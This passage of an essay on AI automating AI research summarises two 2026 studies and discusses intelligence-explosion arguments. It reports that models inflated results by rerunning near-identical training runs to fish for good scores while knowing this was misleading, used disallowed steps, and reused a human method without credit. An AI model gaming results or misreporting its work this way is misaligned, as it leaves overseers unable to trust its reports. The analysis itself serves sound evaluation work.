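At both companies, people choose the direction of the research. An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do this too. Two tests from 2026 examined what happens when AI works without human help.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training method. For comparison, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

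On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that the human method did. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from steps that the rules didn't allow. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15%. In Epoch AI's full report, Fable 5's figure was 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their written reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Somebody therefore has to check everything the models report, which uses up part of the time they save. Inflated results would do more harm in a self-improving system, because each generation would build on results that were partly noise.

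Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of it, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), asked AI agents to produce whole research papers. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power and access to the open internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for a conference. Those reviewers rejected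 both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

The agents did all the engineering, read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. They were poor at deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and at abandoning one that had failed. The agents consulted software reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but they mostly carried on anyway and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Each of the two agents spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

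The two tests cover only one method and two papers, which is not a fair sample of AI research, and they hold the models to a demanding human standard. Epoch AI picked a human method that had worked, but most people who tried to invent a training method in a few weeks would presumably fail too. The reviewers in the other study had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsh. The models were also weaker than the unreleased ones that METR studied. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the second study, explains that most benchmarks of AI research cover only tasks whose success is easy to verify. These two tests at least try to cover the rest.

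Their results are compatible with METR's. AI can double the pace of a laboratory whose staff choose the ideas and catch the errors, yet still be unable to run the laboratory itself. In the bottleneck formula, choosing ideas and judging results are the part that takes as long as before. Epoch AI has begun to divide the work into more than sixty tasks and rate each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. If AI starts to automate the remaining tasks, these ratings should show this earlier than any overall figure.

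### From better AI research to other skills

Even if AI takes over AI research and r is above 1, the resulting models may not outdo people at everything. Chalmers recognized this and suggested that the argument needs only some ability G that machines can use to build machines with more of G, rather than intelligence as a whole. This avoids the objection that intelligence has no single scale. But the argument extends to other abilities people care about, such as persuasion or military planning, only if they rise along with G. Chalmers thought that some of them would, but this is an empirical claim that he could not prove from a definition.

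So far, AI's progress in different domains has been only loosely linked. METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and better training methods would not by themselves supply the millions of graded attempts that other domains lack. If research speeds up mainly where results are easy to check, AI's abilities in mathematics, coding and computer security will move further ahead of its other abilities.

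The best reply is that learning from few examples is itself a problem that AI research could solve. People learn medicine and politics from one lifetime's experience, so it must be possible, and an AI that was brilliant at AI research might find out how to do it. It could also build simulations to practise in, though a simulated hospital would be only as accurate as the knowledge of hospitals used to build it. On this view, the missing data would delay superiority in other domains but not prevent it. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and it would probably differ a lot between domains, since a failed chemistry experiment takes an afternoon and a failed economic policy can take ten years to recognise.

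One test is whether progress at ordinary jobs speeds up along with progress on the index. Epoch AI began testing models on its own staff's work in February 2026, too recently to show whether the pace has changed.
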